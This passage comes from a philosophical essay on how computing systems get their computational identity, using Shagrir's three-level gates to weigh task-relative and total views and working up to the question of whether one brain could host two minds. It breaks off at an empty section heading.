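One could accept Shagrir's claim about contexts and still doubt that anything has to select one of the structures a system implements. We can say that a piece of wood and a piece of metal have the same temperature without an additional fact that singles out temperature from their other properties. Similarly, M and M\* both implement the adder, and that might seem enough to make them both adders.

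Shagrir agrees that it is enough to make them the same implementational type, since any classification by implementation must group them together. But a computational classification might count M as a pair of OR-gates and M\* as an adder, even though M implements the adder too. So something more than implementing the adder must determine M's computational type.

This reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts that computational classification varies with context, because it is derived from that claim and includes no separate evidence for it.

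Shagrir adds that M's internal properties cannot select between the two automata, because the same voltages implement both. His conclusion therefore conflicts with the view that *Miscomputing Individualistically* calls computational individualism. On this view, a system's physical structure fixes its computational structure, given the laws of nature, so neither its environment nor its role in a larger system makes any difference. The essay describes the opposing view, computational externalism, as dominant.

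The four total views, as described so far, are all compatible with individualism. Their defenders can explain how internal facts alone could settle M's identity, by a rule such as "always take the maximal automaton", which doesn't require choosing between the adder and the OR-gates. Shagrir therefore needs an argument against such rules, and he offers one based on computational equivalence.

### One more voltage level

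Suppose we had grouped inputs of 0–1 volt and 1.5–3 volts together as low, but P turns out to respond differently to them. On every total view, P then has a different computational identity from the one we assigned it, even if nobody ever uses the difference. P would no longer be equivalent to a gate of the original three-level design. Shagrir thinks that analogue computation makes the problem worse, because we can divide the values of a device that works with continuous quantities in many more ways. No two such devices might ever belong to the same computational type, which would make the notion of computational equivalence useless.

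The complaint about uniqueness is weaker for digital devices than for analogue ones. Engineers design digital gates so that small differences in input have almost no effect on the output. Real outputs still vary slightly, so someone has to decide how much variation to ignore. A reasonable standard is to ignore any variation that the next component in the circuit doesn't respond to. By this standard, most chips of the same design would be equivalent. Analogue devices pass small differences on, so the same standard would count many of them as different. Neurons may pose a similar problem, since their firing rates can vary by small degrees.

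The other complaint, that M and M\* count as different even when both are only adding, applies to digital and analogue devices alike. Coelho Mollo accepts this result. He holds that devices with two and three stable states should never count as computationally equivalent, because the richer structure makes the three-state device "considerably more versatile". M can do a job that M\* cannot, and describing M only as an adder leaves that out. Shagrir agrees that the devices differ in what they can do, but denies that we therefore have to call them computationally different. Coelho Mollo's point about versatility doesn't show that we do, because it only establishes a difference in what people could use the devices for, which both sides already accepted.

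Dewhurst discusses nearly the same pair of machines, a two-level and a three-level adder, and distinguishes computational equivalence from algorithmic equivalence. The adders are algorithmically equivalent because we can use both to carry out the same mathematical operation, but they are computationally different because one has two types of digit and the other has three. Dewhurst argues that the distinction is useful because anyone who conflated the two notions could overlook the interesting fact that different computational structures can serve the same operation.

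The physical structures of two mechanisms always differ somewhere, and it is unclear how to draw a non-arbitrary line between the differences that matter and those that don't. Dewhurst calls this "a serious issue" and is unsure how best to respond. One option is to accept that no two physical mechanisms are computationally equivalent, which risks reducing the view to absurdity. The other, which follows Piccinini, is to rely on experts, who might say that voltage matters and temperature does not. Dewhurst draws a comparison with anatomy, where no two people's circulatory systems are exactly alike, but specialists can say which aspects of veins, arteries and blood cells matter when they compare them.

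Dewhurst also suggests that the relevant properties are those that a mechanism's processors can detect. This criterion seems better than relying on experts, because an engineer can test it. Two gates would be equivalent if their components didn't respond to the small physical differences between them. But M still wouldn't be equivalent to M\*, because M's gates do respond to the medium level.

Fresco and Miłkowski (2021), in *Mechanistic computational individuation without biting the bullet*, argue that Dewhurst gives up computational equivalence too quickly. They propose that two systems are equivalent if they process the same number of digits, have the same number of processing units and preserve the same input-output relations. For example, suppose gate X has voltage ranges of 0.1–0.5 and 0.6–1.0 volts, and gate X′ has ranges of 0.11–0.5 and 0.61–1.0 volts. Both gates have two digits,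 one processing unit and the same input-output relations, so they are computationally identical.

The same criteria make a hydraulic AND-gate equivalent to an electrical one. Fresco and Miłkowski don't require the two gates to be directly interchangeable. The IBM 709 and IBM 7090 had exactly the same logic diagrams, but the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors, and replacing a transistor in the 7090 with a tube would have stopped it working properly. A suitable converter between the two kinds of signal can overcome such differences. Fresco and Miłkowski therefore reject Henry Schiller's strict test of equivalence, which requires that swapping two components cause no trouble even when the converters stay the same.

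This proposal restores multiple realisability and avoids the conclusion that every device is computationally unique. It doesn't resolve the complaint about M and M\*, because Fresco and Miłkowski say that a difference in the number of digits makes two systems computationally different, even when they perform the same mathematical function.

Their proposal also contains a tension, because they say that whether X and X′ are equivalent depends partly on whether the larger system around them is sensitive to the difference between their voltage ranges. Suppose M is working as an adder in a system that responds only to whether a voltage is high. That system treats medium and low alike, so for it M has two digits, just as M\* does. By this reasoning, M's computational identity would change if we moved it into a system that distinguished medium from low. Fresco and Miłkowski don't draw this conclusion,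 but it would bring their view close to the task-relative one.

### Shagrir's answer to the appeal to relevance

Dewhurst suggests that experts can tell us which properties are relevant. Shagrir accepts this for physics, where a physicist can treat a wooden bar and a metal bar as equivalent if only temperature matters for the phenomenon in question. The physicist can do this because each bar has many physical properties to select from. Shagrir asks what the corresponding set of computational properties would be.

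For Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, a system has only one computational property, its whole mechanism or profile. If M and M\* differ in their whole mechanism or profile, they share no computational property, and an expert has nothing to select. Defenders of the maximal automaton or the full set can include simpler automata among a system's computational properties. An expert can then select the adder and classify M and M\* as equivalent for the purpose of explaining addition. But that computational classification is then based on one implemented automaton and leaves out the others, which Shagrir said was possible.

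Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo might reply that two profiles can be partly similar without being identical. If we merge M's medium level with its low level, its profile becomes that of a two-level adder, which is surely a significant similarity. But to describe that similarity, we have to say that both machines implement the adder. If the similarity is computational, Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo have to count the simpler automaton as part of M's computational identity after all.

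Shagrir's answer is less effective against someone who includes the simpler automata from the start. The physicist who treats the two bars as equivalent doesn't conclude that they are the same kind of object. Likewise, one can treat M and M\* as equivalent for some purpose and still hold that their full structures make them different computational systems. The two sides then agree about every comparison between M and M\* and disagree only about which should be called "individuation".

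### What scientific explanations mention

Shagrir reserves the name for the task-relative comparison on the basis of scientific practice. He describes a device that performs a sensing task by computing AND. Computing AND helps explain how the device performs the task, and the same explanation applies to a two-level device and a three-level one. If this explanation is computational, then computational identity can depend on AND alone.

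He gives three examples in which the explanation mentions a particular function and says nothing of any finer structure. One is the vision scientist David Marr's account of how the visual system detects edges. An edge in an image is a place where brightness changes sharply. Suppose the brightness values along a line are 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30 and 30. The differences between neighbouring values are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2 and 0, and the differences between those are 2, 6, 0, −6 and −2. This last series passes from positive to negative through zero at the value 20, in the middle of the edge. For an image with two dimensions, the corresponding quantity is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions:

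∇²I = ∂²I/∂x² + ∂²I/∂y²

Here I is brightness, and x and y are positions in the image. A system that finds where the Laplacian crosses zero has found candidate edges, which explains how it can detect edges.

Another example is David Robinson's 1989 account of how the brain produces signals of eye position. A signal that gives only the eye's velocity doesn't say where the eye is pointing, but one can calculate the position by integrating velocity over time:

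position(t) = position(0) + ∫₀ᵗ velocity(s) ds

If an eye starts at the centre and turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second, it ends up 10 degrees from the centre. If a group of neurons computes this integral, that explains how they can turn a velocity signal into a position signal.

Shagrir's remaining example is Block's adder, where the AND-gate and the XOR-gate explain why the machine adds. He argues that in all three cases scientists regard the explanation as a good computational one, whether or not the system has a more basic functional profile. Shagrir calls it coherent to deny that these explanations are computational, but thinks that doing so leaves a notion of computation that is "very limited in scope".

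Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a cognitive system computes. In his comment on her work, Shagrir argues that she could not combine this with the view, held by Coelho Mollo, Dewhurst and others, that logical interpretation lies outside computational theory. If a theory could not distinguish AND from OR, the mathematical function would be only a comment added to the theory.

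Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst can reply that the integral does explain the position signal, but call the explanation mathematical or algorithmic and reserve the word "computational" for the mechanism underneath. They would then be using the word differently from most cognitive scientists, but they wouldn't have to reject any scientific finding.

The examples also give defenders of the maximal automaton or the full set little reason to change their minds. An explanation nearly always mentions only some of a thing's properties. A lorry's weight may explain why a bridge collapsed, but we don't classify lorries by weight alone. To infer "the device's computational identity is AND" from "AND explains the sensing", we need the premise that computational identity consists of whatever the current computational explanation mentions. Shagrir finds it natural to link identity and explanation, and notes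 that Coelho Mollo could escape the argument by separating them.

Which of a device's structures we need can also depend on what we want to explain. Suppose we connect P's output to a motor that runs at full speed on a high voltage, at half speed on a medium one and not at all on a low one. Describing P as an AND-gate no longer explains what the motor does, because that description doesn't distinguish half speed from standing still, so we need the three-valued automaton. This is consistent with Shagrir's view, since the task has changed, but it means that scientific practice does not always favour the simpler automaton.

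### Whether the dispute is about words

The two sides disagree on little about M. They accept the same table of voltages and the same list of implemented automata, and they agree that M can do things M\* cannot and that people can use both machines to add. Dewhurst even agrees with Shagrir that a gate's logical function is indeterminate until we know what its states represent. When Shagrir calls M and M\* computationally equivalent with respect to addition, Dewhurst can call them algorithmically equivalent, and no measurement would show either philosopher to be wrong.

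Much of the dispute is therefore about which relation should be called computational equivalence, and we could avoid it by using a separate term for each. Two systems are equivalent for a task if both implement the automaton that the task uses, and totally equivalent if they implement the same full set of automata. Total equivalence amounts to task-relative equivalence for all possible tasks. If two systems implement the same set, they are equivalent for every task that uses any member of it. If their sets differ, some automaton belongs to only one of them, and the systems would not be equivalent for a task that used it.

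This also suggests when each relation is useful. An engineer replacing M in a machine that only adds can use M\*, given suitable signal converters, but a spare part for any future use of M must implement the same full set of automata as M.

Some disagreements would remain even if the terminology changed. One is Dewhurst's worry about circularity. If a theory of mind uses a notion of computation that depends on what mental states represent, it cannot use computation to explain how those states come to represent anything. Another disagreement concerns general claims about systems that perform the same computation, such as the claim that they must have the same mental states. The plausibility of such a claim can depend on what counts as "the same computation".

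Several philosophers have argued that we don't need a single account of individuation. Curtis-Trudel (2019), in *Pluralism and Computational Individuation*, treats descriptions of computing systems as scientific models. A model may leave things out or deliberately distort them, and whether it is good depends on what we want to explain, so two models of the same system need not compete. On this view, the semantic and mechanistic accounts can both be legitimate. The semantic account identifies the tasks involving representation that a system performs, while the mechanistic account identifies the tasks it performs under a description that doesn't mention representation.

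Curtis-Trudel gives an example from processor design. Engineers may want to explain how many instructions a processor completes per second, for instance after changing its pipelining, a technique for starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. A non-semantic model is appropriate here, because the explanation depends on how many clock cycles each instruction takes, not on whether it adds or multiplies. The example is good evidence that computational explanations needn't mention what states represent. It supports the total view less, because a model that classifies instructions by their number of cycles also ignores most of the processor's structure.

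Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating two questions. Non-semantic accounts explain how a formal structure relates to a physical system, while semantic accounts explain what computation the system performs. Williams argues that the two kinds of account are therefore compatible, and that they seem to be rivals because philosophers often present both as answers to a third question, what distinguishes systems that compute from systems that don't.

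This division fits part of the disagreement over M. The table of voltages and the list of automata concern implementation, and the choice between the adder and the OR-gates concerns interpretation. But the dispute between total and task-relative views doesn't exactly match the one between non-semantic and semantic views. Piccinini, for example, thinks context helps determine which of several implemented automata counts, but denies that the relevant facts must be semantic. So showing that semantic and non-semantic accounts are compatible doesn't settle whether one automaton or all of them should count.

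Pluralism can also apply case by case. Shagrir reports that Jonny Lee holds that what a system's states represent affects its computational identity in some cases but not in others. Shagrir is sympathetic to pluralism because the meaning of "computation" has changed greatly over the past century, but he thinks we have good reason to prefer one conception to another if the other is incoherent or applies only to a very narrow range of cases. He would presumably count the functional profile as too narrow, given what he says about explanations in the sciences. A pluralist could answer that a narrow conception is still the right one within its range, as the case of the motor suggests.

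A pluralist still has to solve a problem that *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation* (Curtis-Trudel 2022) describes. Computational explanation seems to require a single description at a time, yet a system that fits one computational description seems to fit many. Curtis-Trudel's solution is to make computational identity relative to a labelling scheme, a way of regarding the system computationally that the context specifies. Under one scheme M is only an adder, and under another it is a pair of OR-gates. Shagrir suspects that answers of this kind, which appeal to the explainer's perspective, are not realist enough for philosophers such as Egan, who think that computational structures are as real as maps or written texts. Whether such answers are realist enough depends on whether the scheme in a given context is fixed by a fact about the machine and its surroundings or by a fact about the person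 explaining it.

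## What picks out the task: content, function or context

If the three-level gate P computes AND or OR depending on its task, something other than its voltages must determine the task. Shagrir appeals to what the voltages represent, Piccinini and Fresco to what the gate does for the larger system around it, and Curtis-Trudel to the context in which someone describes the gate.

To compare these answers, suppose P's output drives a robotic arm. P computes AND if its medium level belongs with low, OR if it belongs with high, and a three-valued function if it stands alone. An account of the task therefore has to specify where medium belongs.

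### Content as a way of grouping voltages

The fourth step of Shagrir's master argument is that the content of a system's states, meaning what they represent, at least partly determines which of the automata it implements defines its computational identity. Suppose P belongs to a machine that sorts fruit. If low and medium outputs both represent apples and high outputs represent oranges, Shagrir classifies P as an AND-gate. If medium outputs represented oranges in a new environment, they would be grouped with high outputs, and P would be an OR-gate, although nothing inside it had changed.

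This is a version of the semantic view of computation, according to which what a system's states represent helps determine what it computes. Shagrir doesn't extend the view to implementation. P implements both automata whatever its voltages represent, and content only selects which of the two counts as its computation.

Many changes of content make no difference to the selection. Suppose low and medium both represent green, and high represents red. If we replace green with apples and red with oranges, low and medium still share one content and high still has another, so P computes the same function. The selection depends on which voltages share a content. By this rule, P would compute the three-valued function if its three levels represented apples, pears and oranges.

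Shagrir places this position between those of Tyler Burge and Frances Egan. Like Burge, he thinks that computational identity depends on content, but he doesn't assume that every change of content alters it. Egan holds that a computational vehicle, the grouped physical states that carry a content, stays the same when its content changes. Shagrir agrees that this can happen, but adds that a change of content can also regroup the physical states, producing a different vehicle.

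Sometimes the contents of inputs and outputs are not enough to pick out one automaton. Two automata may group a system's inputs and outputs in the same way, while one treats an internal physical state as a single state and the other divides it in two. Shagrir then looks at the content of that internal state. If the whole state has one content, the automaton that leaves it undivided counts, and if its two halves have different contents, the automaton that divides it does.

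Whether contents are the same or different determines how the voltages are grouped, but not how the groups are labelled. Even once medium is grouped with low, P is AND or OR depending on which group is labelled 1, and the difference between apples and oranges doesn't determine which group that should be. Shagrir avoids the difficulty in his simplest example by letting the voltages represent the numbers zero and one. To get from a grouping to a particular logical function, the semantic view needs to use more facts about the contents than whether they match.

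One might also object that these examples assume the gate's states have content, which is part of what the semantic view has to establish. Shagrir replies that his opponents mostly agree that computing systems very often carry content, and dispute only whether this content affects what the systems compute. He admits that the master argument does not directly cover systems without content, and relies there on a separate argument that all computing systems have some.

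### What the gate is connected to

Piccinini agrees that context helps select the automaton, but thinks it is enough to know functional relations, such as which external events cause which inputs and what the outputs bring about. This means looking at devices such as keyboards and displays for an artificial computer, and no further than sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a nervous system.

He doesn't see relabelling as a problem, since it "does not alter how the system works or what it's capable of" (quoted in Fresco, Artiga and Wolf 2024, *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*). The remaining problem is how to group the physical states, and the arm seems to help with that.

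| P's output | On-off arm | Graded arm |
|---|---|---|
| low | no movement | no movement |
| medium | no movement | medium movement |
| high | movement | large movement |

The on-off arm responds to medium voltage exactly as it does to low voltage. That is a reason to group the two and call P an AND-gate without saying that any voltage represents anything.

Shagrir points out that the mechanism between the gate and the arm contributes nothing to this result. We could replace the cables and motors with others that produced the same movements, and P's computational identity would stay the same. *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (2019), by Jens Harbecke and Shagrir, defends the general claim that although context helps fix what a system computes, a complete computational explanation need not describe the causal mechanism that connects the system to its context.

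The graded arm is a more serious difficulty. Fresco and colleagues count angles of up to 45 degrees as no movement, 45 to 90 as medium movement and more than 90 as large movement. If only large movements count as movement, P computes AND. If medium movements count too, it computes OR, and if we distinguish all three positions, it computes the three-valued function. A scientist who recorded every voltage and angle would still have no reason to prefer AND to OR, because she would now have to decide how to group movements instead of how to group voltages.

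We can't define movement as a change of a certain number of degrees, because another arm might perform the same task with smaller movements. We also can't define it as whatever the relevant automaton's output produces, because we are using the movements to identify the relevant automaton.

Piccinini holds that computing systems usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses all their functionally distinct inputs and outputs. His reason is that a device with more distinct states than its task requires would be needlessly expensive and awkward to build. The graded arm responds to three levels, so on this view P computes the three-valued function.

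Against this, Fresco and colleagues describe the arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that carries out operations such as addition and comparison. Engineers give it extra inputs that select which operation it performs, so in many contexts part of it goes unused. They add that evolution doesn't guarantee efficient design either, since a predator may not be fast enough to catch its prey every time.

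Piccinini could reply that the unit's maximal task includes the selecting inputs. The unit would then always compute one large function, which takes two numbers and a code for the operation, and which reduces to addition when the code is the one for addition. But an engineer asking why the unit has just produced 12 from 7 and 5 will say that it was adding. The large function is closer to what a total view would pick out. Piccinini also says only that systems "usually" perform their maximal task, so he needs some other way to identify the exceptions. For the graded arm, Fresco and colleagues accept that the three-valued function remains a serious candidate.

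### Functions that extend into the environment

One could look beyond the arm to what its movements achieve. If large movements reach apples and medium ones reach nothing, that seems to favour AND. But Shagrir notes that medium movements might reach small apples, and then we would have to decide whether small apples count. He cites an argument by Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker that this strategy leads to an infinite regress. Shagrir leaves open whether a wider function could settle the matter, but he asks anyone who proposes one to show that it does, without assuming that the gate's states represent apples.

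Nir Fresco's earlier proposal of "long-arm" functions is an attempt to meet this demand. A function is long-arm when its inputs or outputs can lie outside the organism. For example, the input to part of an animal's brain might be a seed and not just the light that reaches the eye. Fresco imagines a brain system that receives a hunger signal and a visual signal of possible food. A hopping mouse might search for food only when both signals are strong, so the system would compute AND. A golden hamster, which hoards food in its cheek pouches, might search when either signal is strong, so a system of roughly the same kind would compute OR.

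The rodent example illustrates how ecology could favour one function over another, but it doesn't clearly require long-arm functions. If the two brain systems produce the same outputs, the difference in the animals' behaviour must come from how other parts of their bodies respond to those outputs, and Piccinini's account can already accommodate that. Treating the seed as the input changes what the system responds to, but not whether it combines its inputs by AND or by OR.

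The later proposal by Fresco and colleagues uses two distinctions. Individuation is narrow if it depends only on what is inside the system, and wide if it can also depend on the surroundings. A function is more proximal or more distal according to how far along a chain of effects it comes. The heart's proximal function is to contract, a more distal one is to pump blood, and a still more distal one is to deliver oxygen. They recommend starting with narrow facts and proximal functions, and moving to wider and more distal ones only when several computational descriptions remain. Some systems never need the later stages because they have only one computational description to begin with.

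These functions are teleological, meaning they are what a part is supposed to do and not merely something it does. On the version Fresco and colleagues favour, a part has a function because past effects of that kind explain why organisms still have the part. For example, hearts exist partly because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. This account also allows for mistakes, since a part can fail to perform its function.

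They apply this to an imaginary species of plankton with two light receptors, each of which distinguishes no light, dim light and bright light. The plankton's visuomotor system, which turns light signals into movement, has the same pattern as P.

| Light at the two receptors | Movement | When finding food is the function | When avoiding competitors is the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| none at either | drifting | 0 | 0 |
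| bright at both | upward | 1 | 1 |
| any other combination | sideways | 0 | 1 |

If the plankton feed near the surface, only upward movement takes them to their food. Sideways movement then counts the same as drifting, and the system computes AND. If the plankton need to get away from competitors of their own species, moving sideways works as well as moving up, and the system computes OR. Fresco and colleagues think that explaining either behaviour gives us more reason to attribute the corresponding two-valued function than the three-valued one.

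This is better than adding another movement to the arm, because natural selection provides a point at which the search can stop. An effect counts if it helped the plankton's ancestors survive and reproduce, regardless of what anyone calls it. Still, the example depends on favourable assumptions. Fresco and colleagues assume that the plankton's motions sort naturally into drifting, sideways and upward, and leave open how to justify this. They also describe sideways movement in the feeding case as part of a random search. If searching sideways sometimes leads to food, it has a use that drifting lacks, so the three-valued description again seems attractive.

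Jack Copeland suggested the objection that we may not need the environment to pick out the task. Suppose the visuomotor system sends its output to another part of the plankton that responds only to the signal for upward movement. That part uses the AND structure, which seems to settle the task inside the animal. Fresco and colleagues agree, provided that what the second part computes is settled. They also accept that two such parts could use different functions, in which case the visuomotor system works as two gates at once.

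In another case, half the plankton move to another continent. The part that used the AND structure still helps them survive there, but it does not use the visuomotor system's output. Fresco and colleagues conclude that the visuomotor system no longer computes anything there, even though it is physically unchanged. They generalise this into the thesis that "there is no actual computation, in itself, outside of a functional context."

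In the other case, which Shagrir suggested, a part that uses the OR structure appears in one plankton by chance and is a physical duplicate of a part that evolved in another. Fresco and colleagues say that the visuomotor system has the function of computing OR only in the plankton whose part evolved. The part that appeared by chance could give its system that function over time, if using OR regularly helped the animal. Many people will find it hard to believe that these two animals, which are physically identical and behave identically, compute different things. On a total view, both animals compute the same thing.

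A popular family of theories explains representation in terms of biological functions, but Fresco and colleagues argue that their proposal does not reintroduce content, because functions alone are not enough for representation. Hearts and legs have functions but represent nothing, and most theories of this family add further conditions, such as the ability to track one object through several cues. The proposal is compatible with the semantic view, but if functions alone can determine whether a system computes AND or OR, a major reason for adopting the semantic view disappears.

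### When content and function disagree

Shagrir describes a case where content and function favour different automata. P still drives the on-off arm, but its outputs also represent fruit.

| P's output | What it represents | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| low | apple | no movement |
| medium | orange | no movement |
| high | orange | movement |

The arm groups medium with low and so selects AND, while the content groups medium with high and so selects OR. Shagrir argues that we have to use OR to explain how the machine sorts things into apples and oranges, because the states of the AND automaton don't correspond to the two kinds of fruit.

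He thinks this leaves his opponents with a dilemma. If they accept the OR explanation as computational, they have let content determine which automaton is relevant. If they reject it, they again disagree with vision scientists, who regard such explanations as computational. Piccinini appears to accept that computational theories sometimes explain tasks that involve representation, so he faces the first difficulty.

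An opponent could try to avoid the dilemma by claiming that content and function always select the same automaton. Shagrir replies that function would then explain what content consists in, which does not threaten the semantic view. Content would still help determine what a system computes.

The fruit case supports content less strongly than Shagrir suggests. He grants that AND may explain the arm's movements, so the gate seems to have two tasks, each with its own automaton. To conclude that content picks out the task, we would have to assume that classifying fruit is the task that matters. Shagrir describes the argument as brief and tentative.

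The source of the content also matters. Suppose a state represents whatever the rest of the system uses it to respond to, and only the arm uses P's output. Then medium can hardly represent oranges, because the arm treats it just like low. The case makes more sense if content depends on causes, so that medium represents oranges because certain oranges produce it, and Shagrir's description suggests something like this. He adds that the machine might never have encountered such an orange, in which case nobody would have noticed the conflict.

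### Whether content is only a gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan treats the everyday content of mental states as a gloss, an interpretation that theorists add but that is not part of the computational theory. In his comment on the book, Shagrir argues that this view conflicts with her realism about computational structures. If everyday content helps determine which mathematical function a system computes, and that content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

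Shagrir's example is a two-voltage gate connected to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In the first arrangement, a sensor sends a high voltage when pressed, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. We would explain this movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second, a sensor sends a low voltage when pressed, and the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed, so we would say that the same gate computes AND. His explanation is that high voltage represents pressure in the first arrangement and low voltage represents it in the second.

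Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the facts which distinguish the arrangements are causal, not semantic. The gate's response to a given voltage depends on its internal organisation, and the way the sensors and the arm affect the overall behaviour depends on their causal connections. These facts may make it convenient to say that a voltage represents pressure, but on her view the representation neither explains the arm's movement nor determines what the gate computes. Once we specify what the gate does under each voltage, she thinks no indeterminacy remains for content to resolve.

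Egan is right that we can predict every movement of the arm from the wiring, without mentioning representation. This answers Shagrir's claim that we need content to explain the movement, but it less clearly answers his question about which mathematical function the system computes. We can describe the arm as moving when either sensor is pressed, which is OR, or as staying still only when both are unpressed, which is AND. The wiring makes both descriptions true. Egan could say that the choice between them doesn't matter, but then it is hard to see why "computes OR" belongs to the theory while "represents pressure" is only a gloss. She could instead say that the causal facts make pressure the natural thing to label 1, which would put her close to Piccinini. She doesn't discuss gates with a medium level in her reply, and there the wiring may also leave open how to group the levels.

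A more recent argument starts from a premise closer to Egan's. Many philosophers infer that if computations are insensitive to content, content has no causal relevance to what we do. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) reject this inference in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*. They argue that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it, because one physical state can realise several formal structures. If they are right, one can defend the importance of content without first establishing the semantic view of computation.

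### Descriptions that depend on context

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context* (2024), suggests that we stop looking for a single kind of fact that always selects the automaton. A system implements a computational model only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a mathematical value to each group. The question of whether the graded arm's gate implements AND or OR is incomplete unless it specifies a scheme.

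Curtis-Trudel compares this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, you can't answer until you know whether they want the number of cards, which might be 52, or of packs, which might be 1. Once the question is clear, only one answer is correct, so counting isn't arbitrary. In the same way, someone who needs to know when to keep clear of the arm will count any movement, and for that purpose the gate computes OR. Someone who needs to know when the arm reaches a high shelf may count only large movements, and then the gate computes AND.

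Some schemes are better than others for a given purpose. Engineers design modern digital circuits to have two stable voltage levels, one near 0 volts and one at about 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group voltages around those levels. A good scheme for a brain has to fit what scientists know about its structure and behaviour, and which scheme does this is an open empirical question. Researchers sometimes choose a scheme because it is familiar or mathematically convenient.

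Curtis-Trudel allows that a rock might implement every computation under some scheme or other. On the proposal, this is harmless because schemes suited to explaining vision refer to features such as the firing rates of neurons, which rocks lack.

A drawback of this proposal is that if the best schemes for brains don't apply to digital computers, then digital computers don't compute relative to those schemes. Curtis-Trudel accepts this and advises scientists to say which scheme they are using. The proposal is also neutral on whether any scheme is privileged by the nature of things, so it explains how we can describe a system well without settling whether the system has a computational identity of its own.

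### Does the answer depend on an observer?

Task-relative individuation seems to support Searle's claim that computation depends on observers, because moving a gate from the metal press to the burglar alarm changes what the gate computes.

That change, however, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a property can depend on a system's surroundings and still be objective. Whether a key fits the front door depends on the lock, which is outside the key, but not on what a passer-by thinks. Likewise, whether the press closes when the operator uses only one hand depends on how someone has wired it. An observer who describes its safety feature as "either hand is enough" is mistaken, and someone could lose a finger as a result.

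Other ways of fixing a system's task also don't depend on how anyone describes the system. Natural selection gave the plankton's visuomotor system its function long before any biologist studied it. A designer's plans are facts about a mind, but a historian can discover them or be wrong about them, just as with what a user does with a machine. Calling an adder a pair of OR-gates doesn't make it one, although connecting it to something that uses its outputs that way might.

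These sources can conflict, though. An engineer may build Shagrir's three-level machine as an adder, and a customer may use it as two OR-gates. Two customers could even use the same outputs differently at the same time. There are objective facts about what each person does, but unless one of these facts has priority, the machine has more than one task. Whether it is "really" an adder depends on whether design outranks use, which the facts about the machine's history do not settle.

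The charge is harder to answer when the task comes from an explainer's interests. The graded arm and its surroundings may stay the same while one person asks when to stand clear and another asks when the arm reaches the shelf. Each question has an objective answer, but we choose which one to ask. Shagrir is willing to give up a strong form of objectivity about computation, and thinks scientists can still discover what systems compute. This seems reasonable for arms and adders, but much harder to accept for anyone who believes that having a mind consists in performing the right computation, since whether a person is in pain surely doesn't depend on what somebody else wants explained.

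## Thought experiments on one system with several minds

Some people believe that having a mind consists in performing the right computation. The standard formulation of this belief is what Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis, which states that "the right kind of computational structure suffices for the possession of a ...". If the thesis is true, any system that implements the structure has a mind, whatever it is made of. The thesis is stronger than the claim that brains compute, since a brain might compute and still owe its mind partly to its chemistry, body or evolutionary history. A closely related view, computational functionalism, ties the functional roles of mental states to computational roles. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes computational functionalism as probably the dominant view among computer scientists.

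Chalmers supports this kind of view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that interact in the same way. The organisation of the brain never changes, so the person behaves as before. If experience faded during the replacement, the person would not notice, which is hard to believe.

Chalmers's conditions on implementation keep the thesis that implementing the right computation is sufficient for having a mind from implying that rocks have minds. Shagrir argues in *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012) that, even with these conditions, the thesis could still imply that one brain has two minds.

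### From gates to minds

Shagrir builds the case out of his three-level gates, in a companion paper called *Computation, implementation, cognition*. The argument has three steps:

1. Assume that implementing a certain complex automaton is enough for having a mind. Shagrir calls any automaton of this kind a MIND.
2. Engineers could in principle build a MIND from such gates, so that the same system also implements an equally large second automaton.
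3. If the second automaton is a MIND too, the system has two minds.

The designer has some choice over the second automaton. A chain of four P gates is four ANDs if medium counts as 0 and four ORs if it counts as 1. If we alternate P with R, which computes AND under both groupings, the chain R-P-R-P is still four ANDs under the first grouping but is AND, OR, AND, OR under the second.

In a variant, every gate computes the same function under both groupings, as R does. The system then implements one MIND twice, and the two instances can be in different states at the same moment. One might experience a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one. Neither has to be aware of the other's experience.

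Shagrir thinks the laws of nature allow such systems, but he offers no proof, partly because nobody knows what it takes for an automaton to be a MIND.

He doesn't discuss a further difficulty with the gates, which is that a three-level device can't be a NOT-gate under both groupings. Given a medium input, it would have to output high (1) when medium counts as 0, but low (0) when medium counts as 1. A device that is a NOT-gate under one grouping has a constant output under the other.

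One of Shagrir's own examples fails for a similar reason. He takes a gate to compute XOR when medium counts as 0, and NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, when medium counts as 1. But if one input is high and the other medium, XOR requires a high output and NAND a low one, so no gate can compute both. It would be surprising if a mind needed no gates of this sort, so a system built only from three-level gates would probably implement a MIND under one way of counting medium and something much simpler under the other.

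A fourth voltage level solves the problem. The levels, from lowest to highest, stand for the pairs 00, 01, 11 and 10, where the first digit belongs to one automaton and the second to the other. A gate can then compute any function of the first digits and, independently, any function of the second digits. However, the second automaton's 0 covers the lowest and highest voltages but not the two in between. Shagrir had noted that his gates satisfy the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that only similar physical states may be grouped together. The four-level gates don't satisfy it, so someone who accepts the proposal could refuse to count the second mind.

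Egri-Nagy (2017), in *The Algebraic View of Computation*, argues without using gates that one system could have several minds. Let n be the smallest number of states a mind needs. There are nⁿ ways of mapping n states to n states, and the algebraic structure that contains all of them also contains the structure of every possible n-state mind. A physical system that implemented the whole structure could therefore have several minds embedded in it. This doesn't show that the system would run two minds at once, as Shagrir's construction does if it works, because a system can contain the rules of both without running them together. Wolpert and Korbel's result about universal machines has the same limitation.

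### Three difficulties and Chalmers's answer

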